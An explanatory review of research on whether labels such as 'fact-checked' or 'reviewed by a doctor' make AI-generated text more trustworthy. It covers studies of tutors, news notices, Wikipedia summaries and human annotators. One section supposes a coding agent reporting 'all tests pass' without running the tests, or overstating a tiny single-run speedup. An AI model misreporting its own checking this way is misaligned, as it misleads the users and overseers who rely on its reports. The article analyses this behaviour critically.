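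One claim caused most of the errors. The article correctly reported that dramas had the highest average rating, but concluded that audiences universally preferred serious stories. Code can confirm the average, but recognising that the average doesn't support the conclusion takes a different kind of judgment. Some participants missed the problem too.

Participants did slightly better than the checker overall, at 76% against 71%. We can't tell whether the checker helped them, because the study had no comparison group without access to AI tools. Participants' confidence averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all the verdicts they submitted, including those on other claims in the article. It was lower, at 4.8, for claims they judged unverifiable, which suggests that they had some sense of when the evidence was insufficient.

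Many participants relied on agreement between tools. One said he was mostly sure of an answer if both AI tools gave it, and completely sure if his own chart showed the same. The automatic checker and the chatbot both used GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. A chart is a more independent check of a calculation, and participants opened the chart tool after the automatic checker 55 times. But a correct chart of average ratings would only have confirmed that dramas came first, without exposing the faulty conclusion.

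Some participants trusted the AI more when they could see how it had reached an answer. One liked the automatic checker because it displayed its steps, and another read the chatbot's code. It is unclear whether this improved their verdicts. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Perrault in which only one of five kinds of explanation improved people's performance, and only slightly.

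Trust could also collapse after a single error. One participant got a wrong verdict from the automatic checker early on and stopped using it for the rest of the session. He avoided its later mistakes on misleading claims, but he also missed its verdicts on true claims, which were almost always right.

### When a model reports checking its own work

A chatbot or coding agent may finish by stating that it has run the tests, opened the sources or compared the figures. This statement looks like a review mark, but it comes from the same system that did the work. In Donath's terms it is a conventional signal, since a model can write "all tests pass" just as easily without running any.

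Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 work. It tests them all, and 780 of the working programs and 40 of the faulty ones pass. If the agent reports "all tests pass" only for those programs, 95% of the programs with that statement work. If it also adds the statement to 100 of the faulty programs that failed, the figure falls to 85%, but the user sees the same statement on all of them.

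A report can also mislead when the model did the checking it claims. An agent might try ten ways to speed up a program and find that the best one makes it 2% faster in a single run. If it then reports that it tested the new version and found it faster, the user could expect too much from the program, because a difference that small could disappear in a second run.

A log of the commands and their results is better evidence than the model's summary if separate software records the log and the model can't edit it. The user can then see whether a test took place, but still has to judge whether it was the right one. The film-data checker, for example, ran code, but it could calculate the dramas' average correctly and still give the wrong verdict on the claim.

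Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, labels its articles "Fact-checked by Grok". Grok is xAI's model, and it also generates the articles. Readers might think a second party has reviewed the text, as they would if the label named a human editor.

A model can find some of its own mistakes, particularly if it looks up sources again. But if it wrote a false date because its sources were wrong or it misread them, it may miss the error when it checks. The fact-check line doesn't show which sentences Grok checked, what it compared them with or whether it changed anything. The line also looks the same on good and bad articles, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

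The line could still deserve some trust if checking removed many errors before publication. To measure that, independent reviewers would need to count the errors in both the drafts from before the check and the published versions.

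## How readers respond when AI output is marked as checked by a person

Grokipedia's fact-check line names the same AI model that wrote the articles. A mark can instead name a person, who has a reputation to lose and whom readers may be able to question. But a line such as "written by AI, checked by a doctor" also discloses that AI wrote the text, and such disclosure tends to lower trust, so the line could raise or lower trust overall.

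### A tutor's name on AI study materials

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. The course covers microeconomics for five weeks, then macroeconomics for five weeks. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer uploaded slides, readings and assessment guidance to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from the documents a user gives it. For each week's topic, the tool produced a ten-minute podcast, frequently asked questions, and a study guide with questions and model answers.

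The graduate teaching assistant who led the course's tutorials compared all the AI-generated materials with the source documents, checking, for example, that definitions matched the slides and that the documents supported the quiz answers. If a passage was vague or didn't fit the course, she changed the instructions or had the tool rewrite it. Students then received the materials with her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Using them was voluntary, but more than 70 of the 85 students listened to each podcast.

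The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had any the year before, when another 85 students took the course. The same people taught it in both years, and each half was worth 50 marks in a single exam. Dang and Nguyen could therefore compare four averages:

| Half of the course | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (never had AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
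| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25 only) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

Their method assumes that without the materials, macroeconomics marks would also have fallen by 1.61, to 32.51. The actual average was 34.85, so the estimated advantage is 2.34 marks out of 50. More than two thirds of that comes from the fall in microeconomics. The rise in macroeconomics was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

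The result for weaker students is larger, but it also comes partly from students doing worse in microeconomics, the half without AI materials. In British universities, 60% is the boundary for an upper-second-class result, which many employers ask for. The number of students below it fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. Together, these changes give an estimated reduction of 24.7 percentage points in the share of marks below the boundary, almost half of which comes from the rise in microeconomics.

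The estimate at the boundary is more robust than the average. When Dang and Nguyen left out the eight students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in 2023/24, the average advantage shrank to 1.41 marks and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect at the boundary was still about 20 points.

Other explanations remain possible. With only one earlier year, it is unclear whether marks in the two halves normally rise and fall together. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on macroeconomics because it had podcasts, which would raise their marks in that half and lower them in the other even if nobody learned more overall. Dang and Nguyen point out that such a shift should have weakened the correlation between students' marks in the two halves, but the correlation became stronger. That increase could also be due to chance.

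The exam is another possible cause. The 2024/25 paper was a spare that the examiner had written alongside the previous year's, so nobody could have adapted it to the new materials. Its microeconomics questions could still have been harder.

### What the course can't show about the label

Even if the materials caused the whole gain, the label may have contributed nothing. The extra material, the tutor's corrections and the label all came together, and no group received the same materials unchecked or unlabelled. Answering practice questions also helps people remember a subject, whoever wrote the questions. Dang and Nguyen recommend experiments that vary the corrections and the label separately.

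Dang and Nguyen attribute the gains to reducing what they call the judgement burden, the knowledge and effort a student needs to separate usable AI output from the rest. Weaker students have less of that knowledge, so they should benefit most when a tutor does the sorting for them. Dang and Nguyen cite an experiment in Kenya in which an AI business adviser helped stronger entrepreneurs and harmed weaker ones. Both groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

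About three quarters of the average gain in the economics course came from the bottom fifth of students, as this theory predicts. But extra notes on the basics would mainly help students who had not yet learned them, even if nobody had to worry about errors. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

### What students said about the label

Exam marks don't measure trust, so the evidence on trust comes from 36 students who gave interviews or feedback after the exam. A research assistant with no teaching role took notes, and the quotations come from those notes rather than recordings.

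Some students were suspicious at first. One had seen ChatGPT make mistakes in summaries, and another opened the list of questions expecting "something silly". Leila said she was "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" until she learned of the check, then "relaxed and actually learned". Hamza said the verification made him "more critical, not less".

Dang and Nguyen take Hamza's response as a sign that the label did not end students' scrutiny. But he went on to say he had stopped asking whether the material was right and begun asking deeper questions about it. He was thinking harder about economics, but apparently wasn't looking for errors any more than Leila was. If the tutor had missed a wrong definition, Hamza's questions might have exposed it, but only by accident.

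Another student, Ravi, said he could "focus on understanding rather than fact-checking". That is a benefit if the materials are accurate but a risk if they aren't. Dang and Nguyen don't report how many errors the tutor corrected or how many remained, so we can't tell whether the students' trust was calibrated. Producing and checking a week's materials took about half an hour. If the tutor listened to the whole podcast at normal speed, she had at most 20 minutes for everything else.

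### Why it mattered that students knew the tutor

Matteo said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]." Grace took the verification note seriously because it named someone she had talked to in tutorials.

These students had information that readers of a review mark usually lack. They had heard the tutor explain the subject, so they had some idea whether she would recognise a mistake. They could also question her about an error at the next tutorial, so a careless approval could embarrass her. This gave her a reason to check properly and the students a reason to believe that she had.

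Dang and Nguyen suspect that a stranger's name, or no name, would carry less weight. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it because every student received the same label.

Readers who know the checker may still not know how thoroughly she checked. A tutor's explanations in class show that she understands economics, but not how long she spent checking this week's podcast. Dang and Nguyen warn that if a university produces more AI material without giving staff more time to check it, the label will stay the same while the checking gets worse. They recommend keeping a record of what each person checked and when.

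### Medical advice from a doctor, an AI or both

Experiments can isolate the effect of a label by attaching different labels to the same text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this with answers to four patients' questions about quitting smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Different groups saw the answers attributed to a physician, an AI, or an AI together with a physician. The first study had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 from the United Kingdom.

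In both studies, people rated advice labeled as a physician's as more reliable and more empathetic than advice with either of the other labels. The gap was modest. In the first study, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would have given a higher reliability rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants in the second study were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

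The comparison between the two AI labels is the most relevant to review marks, because both disclose AI and only one adds a physician. In the second study, the AI-plus-physician label described a chatbot's answers as "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". People rated these answers about the same as answers labeled as coming from the AI alone. The experiments could have missed a small benefit, but the physician's involvement clearly did not make up for the trust lost by mentioning AI.

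All of the answers were ChatGPT drafts that a physician had edited and checked, so the label naming both was the accurate one. People trusted the same text more when the label left out the AI.

Participants couldn't know this, and they could reasonably expect more from a doctor's own advice than from a chatbot's answer that a doctor has revised. Giving no credit at all for the revision is harder to justify. It would make sense if people assumed that the doctor had barely looked at the text, or that the AI rarely made mistakes a doctor could fix, but Reis and colleagues did not ask about either assumption.

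The wording may matter too, because "Revised by a doctor" leaves it unclear who had the final say. In another study they cite, people trusted a human and an AI working together more if they were assured that humans would keep control of the decision.

Linking a person to an AI can also reduce trust in the person. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administrative work. The average trustworthiness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.66 for administrative use, and the ratings for diagnostic and treatment use did not differ significantly from the administrative rating. Readers may therefore trust a doctor less when she puts her name to AI text, which would make her name less effective as support for the text.

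Readers also judge advice by whether it sounds right. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more than who gave it. The experiment did not include a review mark, but if the same holds for such marks, they will help least when correct advice seems wrong, which is when readers most need them.

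### News articles that editors have reviewed

Newsrooms that use AI often want to assure readers that an editor has approved the result. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested notices modelled on those of real news organisations. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute and analysed the answers of 34, excluding six who had overlooked or skipped at least one notice.

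Each participant read 12 short articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. The first four had no notice. The other eight had either a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", or a long one. The long notice described what the AI had done, said that human editors or journalists had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

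| | No notice | One line | Long notice with editors' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3–15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3–15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source readers asked to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The long notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. The overall fall in subscriptions could be due to chance. The fall was clearer for articles written mostly by AI. Of the 18 people who saw the long notice on these articles, only four would have subscribed.

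These results don't show that the editors' review put readers off, because the long notice also took more time to read and gave more detail about the AI's work. Either difference could have outweighed a benefit from the review. To isolate the effect of mentioning the review, an experiment would need two notices of similar length, only one of which mentioned an editor. The articles without a notice always came first, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison with them.

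The review described in the notices was fictional. Prajod and colleagues only deleted a paragraph from the articles ChatGPT had largely written when the text was too long, so readers who disregarded the claim of review were right, though they could not have known it.

Participants asked to see the source most often when they had the long notice, even though it said that editors had reviewed the article. Curiosity about the topic probably explains part of this. In interviews, 22 people gave interest as a reason for looking at a source, and 19 mentioned trust.

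Of the same 34 readers, 22 preferred the long notice to the single line, and some missed the assurance of human approval in the shorter version. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) similarly cites a survey in which more people were comfortable with news made by a mix of people and AI (30%) than with AI-generated news (19%). Readers may want a person to be involved without trusting a particular article more because a notice mentions one.

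Two participants said they cared less about what a notice disclosed than who disclosed it, because they trusted certain outlets and journalists to use AI responsibly. Matteo trusted his tutor for a similar reason. The outlet in the experiment was invented, so its unnamed editors had no reputation for readers to rely on. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), a later paper based on the same experiment, reports that readers also suggested signals for a whole outlet, and short notices they could open for more detail.

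### Wikipedia's "unverified" summaries

A publisher can also label an AI text as not yet checked. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, tried this with AI summaries meant to make difficult articles easier to read. *Simple Article Summaries*, the project's page on MediaWiki, describes a summary tagged "unverified" that stayed closed until a reader clicked on it. Once editors had a procedure for checking summaries, the tag would change to "verified" on those they approved.

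The Wikimedia Foundation first tested a summary of the article on dopamine with eight people, asking them what the "unverified" tag meant and whether they would trust the summary. The Foundation's *Setup and run Userlytics test of article summarization* (2024) reports that they had "an appropriate level of trust" in it, but the project page calls this "a high level of trust". Neither page states how accurate the summary was or how participants interpreted the tag, so we can't tell whether their trust was appropriate.

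In December 2024 the Foundation offered summaries to people who had installed a Wikipedia browser extension. They opened 825 of the 10,198 summaries displayed, and about three quarters of the 101 who answered a question found the summary useful. Wikipedia editors later checked the summaries and found inaccuracies and promotional language, according to *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025), an article in the editors' own newspaper. Readers who need a simpler version of an article would have difficulty noticing such errors.

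On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI summaries for mobile readers who opted in. The announcement described the summaries as "machine-generated, but editor-moderated", according to PC Gamer's *Wikipedia pauses AI summary experiment*. The Foundation was still planning a survey to find out how moderation should work.

Editors objected at once to the Wikimedia Foundation's planned trial of AI summaries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation". Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* reports another editor's complaint that the earlier "discussion" the Foundation cited had only one participant, a Foundation employee. The Foundation called off the trial before it began, and its *Deploy Summaries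 pilot to 20% of anonymous mobile users for 5341 articles* (2025) describes work on summaries as "indefinitely paused".

The tag could not resolve these objections. Editors feared for the reputation of the whole site, but the tag only warned readers about one summary. A reader who finds a mistake at the top of a Wikipedia article may blame Wikipedia even if the summary is tagged. The tag was also irrelevant to the complaint that the Foundation had made its plans without the editors.

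If checking each summary took five minutes, volunteers would have needed about 445 hours to change "unverified" to "verified" on all 5,341 articles in the trial. Editors at a 2024 conference session had asked for some control over AI text, but preferred arrangements that required little work from them in advance.

This dispute shows how editors reacted, but not how readers would have. *Simple summaries on Mobile and Desktop Web* records that the Wikimedia Foundation studied readers' reactions in early 2025. The study was designed to assign people at random to a good summary, a bad one or none, and to ask about their trust in Wikipedia before and after. The results would help show whether the editors were right about the site's reputation, but the Foundation circulated the report internally.

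### When a review mark raises trust

The economics students found a review mark reassuring, while the participants in the medical experiments showed no sign of being reassured by one. The most obvious difference is who did the checking. The students' label named a tutor they met regularly, whereas the medical label mentioned an unnamed doctor on an unfamiliar platform. The news notices were even vaguer, referring to "human editors" whom readers could not look up or question.

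But the students reported their own reactions, and their tutor's label may have affected them less than they thought. An experiment could measure how much familiarity matters by giving several groups the same AI text and telling each group that it was checked by someone they know, a named stranger or an anonymous person.

The effect also depends on who readers would otherwise think wrote the text. The mark can reasonably raise trust among readers who already know that AI wrote it, since they learn only about the review. Readers who assumed a human author also learn about the AI, and may end up trusting the text less than if it had no mark. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

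This gives publishers a reason to advertise the review and leave out the AI. "Reviewed by a doctor" could be true of a chatbot's answer, but many readers would probably think a doctor wrote the answer too. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, participants rated text drafted by ChatGPT highest when the label mentioned only a physician. A publisher that discloses both the AI and the review risks losing trust to one that discloses only the review, even if its checking is just as careful.

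## How many errors human reviewers of AI annotations catch

Readers can't see how carefully somebody checked an AI annotation, but researchers can measure it by giving reviewers annotations with known errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. The number missed depends heavily on the kind of error.

### How a label becomes "human-verified"

In the usual process, a model proposes a label, a person accepts or changes it, and a database records the item as human-verified. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes a careful version of this process, in which language models proposed topic tags for 257 research papers and reviewers compared every tag with the paper and the tag's definition. The reviewers also looked for tags the models had left out, and they recorded a reason for each correction. The workflow they followed keeps the models' original labels alongside the corrections.

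If the model leaves something out, the reviewer has no wrong label to reject. The reviewer may also accept a wrong label because it sounds plausible or because correcting it takes longer. The record may then show only that a review took place.

Reviewers can catch errors even when they work quickly. *OpenVeil* (2026) presents software that finds people in farm videos so that researchers can blur them before publication. The reviewer spent a median of 0.6 seconds on each frame, yet removed 1,763 of the 6,362 boxes that the software had drawn around supposed people. A quick look may be enough to distinguish a calf from a farmer. In a random sample of 271 boxes drawn by language models, the reviewer found 17 errors, or 6%. Measuring how many errors the reviewer missed would require a second, independent check.

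A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers each examined 60 labels by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro and changed none. In *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI systems on public comments about US regulations, a reviewer upheld 97 of 102 labels. Nearly all the labels may have been right, or the reviewers may have found it hard to disagree with a label they had already seen. Both papers acknowledge that this kind of confirmation is weaker evidence than independent labelling.

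### Which errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 2,784 people caught planted errors. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in similar tables.

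| Error in the "AI" figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Reviewers could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand rules such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. Reviewers still missed more than two thirds of these errors, although the rules were on every screen.

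The reviewer in the earlier example caught half the errors and raised accuracy from 90% to about 95%. A reviewer who caught 82% would raise it to 98%, and one who caught 31% would raise it only to 93%. A review mark therefore deserves much less trust if the AI's typical mistakes are conceptual.

Reviewers also reject correct labels. One figure in the experiment was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

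Half the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 68% and 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, though the bonus was only £0.75.

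People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked it. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey about attitudes to AI, and they performed much like the people who liked it. These participants are probably more like the reviewers a company would get by hiring from the same website without asking about attitudes.

### How seeing the AI's answer changes people's own

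Everyone in that experiment saw an "AI" figure, so the results can't show what people would have answered without one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of difference with 410 crowd workers, some of whom worked unaided while others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The main task was to sort 200 quotations from community conversations in New York by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

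The last row of the table uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. It treats the people's labels as correct.

| | People worked unaided | People saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

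GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but a developer who tested them against the reviewed labels would rate GPT-4 much higher than a developer who tested them against the unaided labels. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Annotators who saw suggestions found 19 quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while unaided annotators found 4.

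This pull towards a suggestion is called anchoring. The reviewed labels weren't necessarily worse, because the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have drawn attention to some that people had overlooked. But the five people's agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control, gives a similar warning about annotators who share a bias.

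The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate them. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

Anchoring can also affect people who are free to edit AI suggestions. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance videos, with AI suggestions for half of the videos. Participants could edit, rename, split or delete the suggestions, but their annotations still resembled one another more than when they worked unaided. The variety of event names hardly changed, so the suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where events began and ended. Here the suggestions did save time, cutting the average from 190 to 146 seconds per video.

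In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for signs of arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They gave each diagnosis before seeing the AI's and could then change their own. The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the AI's diagnosis matched the label in a public database 70% of the time.

The students changed only 243 of their 2,550 diagnoses after seeing the AI's. By the database's labels, 184 of the changes were improvements and 59 were mistakes, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the students' final diagnosis matched its answer 52% of the time, or in about 400 cases. At most 59 of those matches can have come from switching to the AI's answer. In the rest, the student had made the same mistake before seeing it, so the 52% overstates how much the students relied on the AI.

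The gain looked smaller when a radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays again. They found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, the AI led to 61 improvements and 40 mistakes, a gain of 1.5 points. Most of the original gain had come from the ambiguous X-rays, where the AI steered students towards the answers in the database that had supplied both its training labels and the labels used to score them. The new graders often disagreed with one another, so their grades aren't certain either. But a study that trains an AI and scores its users with labels from the same source can make the AI's help look more valuable than it is.

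### How well reviewers judge their own checking

Schroeder and colleagues found that people who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Perry and colleagues that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

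*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university, conducted over six months with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four maths problems that participants could use ChatGPT to solve. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct. The paper gives two figures for how far confidence exceeded accuracy, 32.2 and 34.6 percentage points, which put confidence at 80.0% or about 82%. Fewer participants, about 69%, thought they could prove their answer was right.

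These numbers suggest serious overconfidence, but they come from small samples with no comparison group. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, while the accuracy figure seems to cover everyone who answered, so the two percentages may describe different people. Hümmer and colleagues also asked people whether they could verify an answer but did not test whether they could.

Some people say they are willing to skip checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses AI to write literature reviews and requires the user's approval at three points. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 people rated their trust in AI summaries without additional human checking at 3.02 out of 5 on average, and 35% gave a 4 or 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more. The researchers did not measure how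 carefully anyone checked, but a user who trusts unchecked summaries could easily give all three approvals without checking.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software developers about reviewing code changes, and 64.9% said they initially trusted changes written by AI less than those written by people. For AI-written changes, 61.1% wanted more evidence, and 43.9% would block a change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for human-written changes.

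They may not act on this caution. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is when careful review would have helped most.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers

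AI labels are often better than the crowd labels they replace, which might make human review seem less important. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared the two on tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. Thirteen language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement.

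| | Seven tasks with more agreement among the PhD students | Seven tasks with less |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Language models with the PhD students | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

The table leaves out the oldest model, which did worse. The other models agreed with the PhD students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and crowd workers agreed with the students less than those models did. Agreement with the students doesn't show that a label is correct. The students were the paper's own authors and had no training for the individual tasks, so a trained team might have set a higher standard.

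Some crowd labels may come from AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that 83.7% of 49 survey participants on Mechanical Turk showed signs of using a language model, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific, a rival site.

AI labels aren't reliable for every task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither people nor models labelled evaluative language consistently enough to train other software. It recommends testing models on each new task.

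Human review can make labels worse when the AI is more accurate than the available reviewers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 AI labels are right, and a reviewer corrects half of the 50 errors but also changes 5% of the right labels to wrong ones. That fixes 25 labels and spoils about 48, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. Readers would still have good reason to trust these labels, but the human check is no reason to trust them more.

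### Why rare errors are harder to notice

As AI improves, reviewers see fewer errors, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them.

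If the same rates applied to AI annotations, a reviewer checking 1,000 annotations by each of two models would miss 35 of the poor model's 500 errors and 3 of the good model's 10. The good model's approved annotations would still be more accurate, at 99.7% compared with 93%. But anyone who assumed that reviewers caught 93% of the good model's errors, as they did with the poor model's, would overestimate how much the review helped.

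These experiments used tasks such as finding a letter on a screen or a weapon in a baggage scan, so the effect may be larger or smaller for captions and labels. It is still a reason to think that reviewers would catch a smaller share of a good model's errors than Beck and colleagues found. Four or seven of every ten figures in their experiment were wrong, so reviewers saw errors often enough to stay alert. People caught as many later errors when the first three figures were all right as when they were all wrong, but three figures may be too few to change what a reviewer expects.

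### How to make a review more informative

One remedy is to have people review the items most likely to be wrong. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the PhD students. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and about 25% when they were split. The researchers therefore recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree and use them to improve the instructions. On one task, clearer instructions raised agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64.

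*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) applies a similar idea to two collections of sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% of the items examined had errors. A language model directed reviewers to the most likely errors, which reduced the cost of review without making it less accurate. Correcting the errors raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points.

Reviewing only the items on which the models disagree misses errors that all the models make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the items on which they agree. This approach also leaves most of the items unreviewed, so a "human-verified" mark on the whole collection would be misleading.

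Another remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's suggestion, as the students with the X-rays did. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research on medical images in which people relied too heavily on a computer's marks, especially when they saw them from the start. Answering first takes about as much work as labelling without AI, but it gives the publisher an independent opinion and a record of which answers changed after the reviewer saw the AI's suggestion. Baltay and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis first, so they could not measure how many errors answering first prevented.

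Publishers can also plant known errors. Airport security software similarly adds fake weapons to scans of real bags, which lets supervisors see how many each screener finds. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting also helps people find real targets. Students searched screens full of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, adding screens with a known target, and showing the students afterwards where it was, raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%.

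In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters on the screens the researchers planted got no better at finding the other. If this result carries over to annotations, planting wrong digits would not help reviewers notice broken rules, the errors that Beck and colleagues found reviewers miss most often.

Publishers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, but the estimate is accurate only if both kinds are equally hard to find. Suppose a publisher adds 100 wrong captions to 10,000 captions written by AI, and the reviewer catches 60 of them along with 300 real errors. If the real errors are equally hard to find, the 300 are 60% of all the real errors, so another 200 remain and about 98% of the approved captions are right. If the real errors are harder to find and the reviewer caught only 30% of them, 700 remain and about 93% of the approved captions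 are right.

Finally, publishers can record who checked each item, whether they saw the AI's label first, what they changed and how long they took. This would reveal reviewers who approved everything in seconds, but time alone is a poor measure of quality. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent on the task and accuracy, although slower reviewers were somewhat more accurate once the analysis adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. Readers would learn more from a mark that gave the reviewer's results, such as "caught 60 of 100 planted errors", than from one with only a name and a date.
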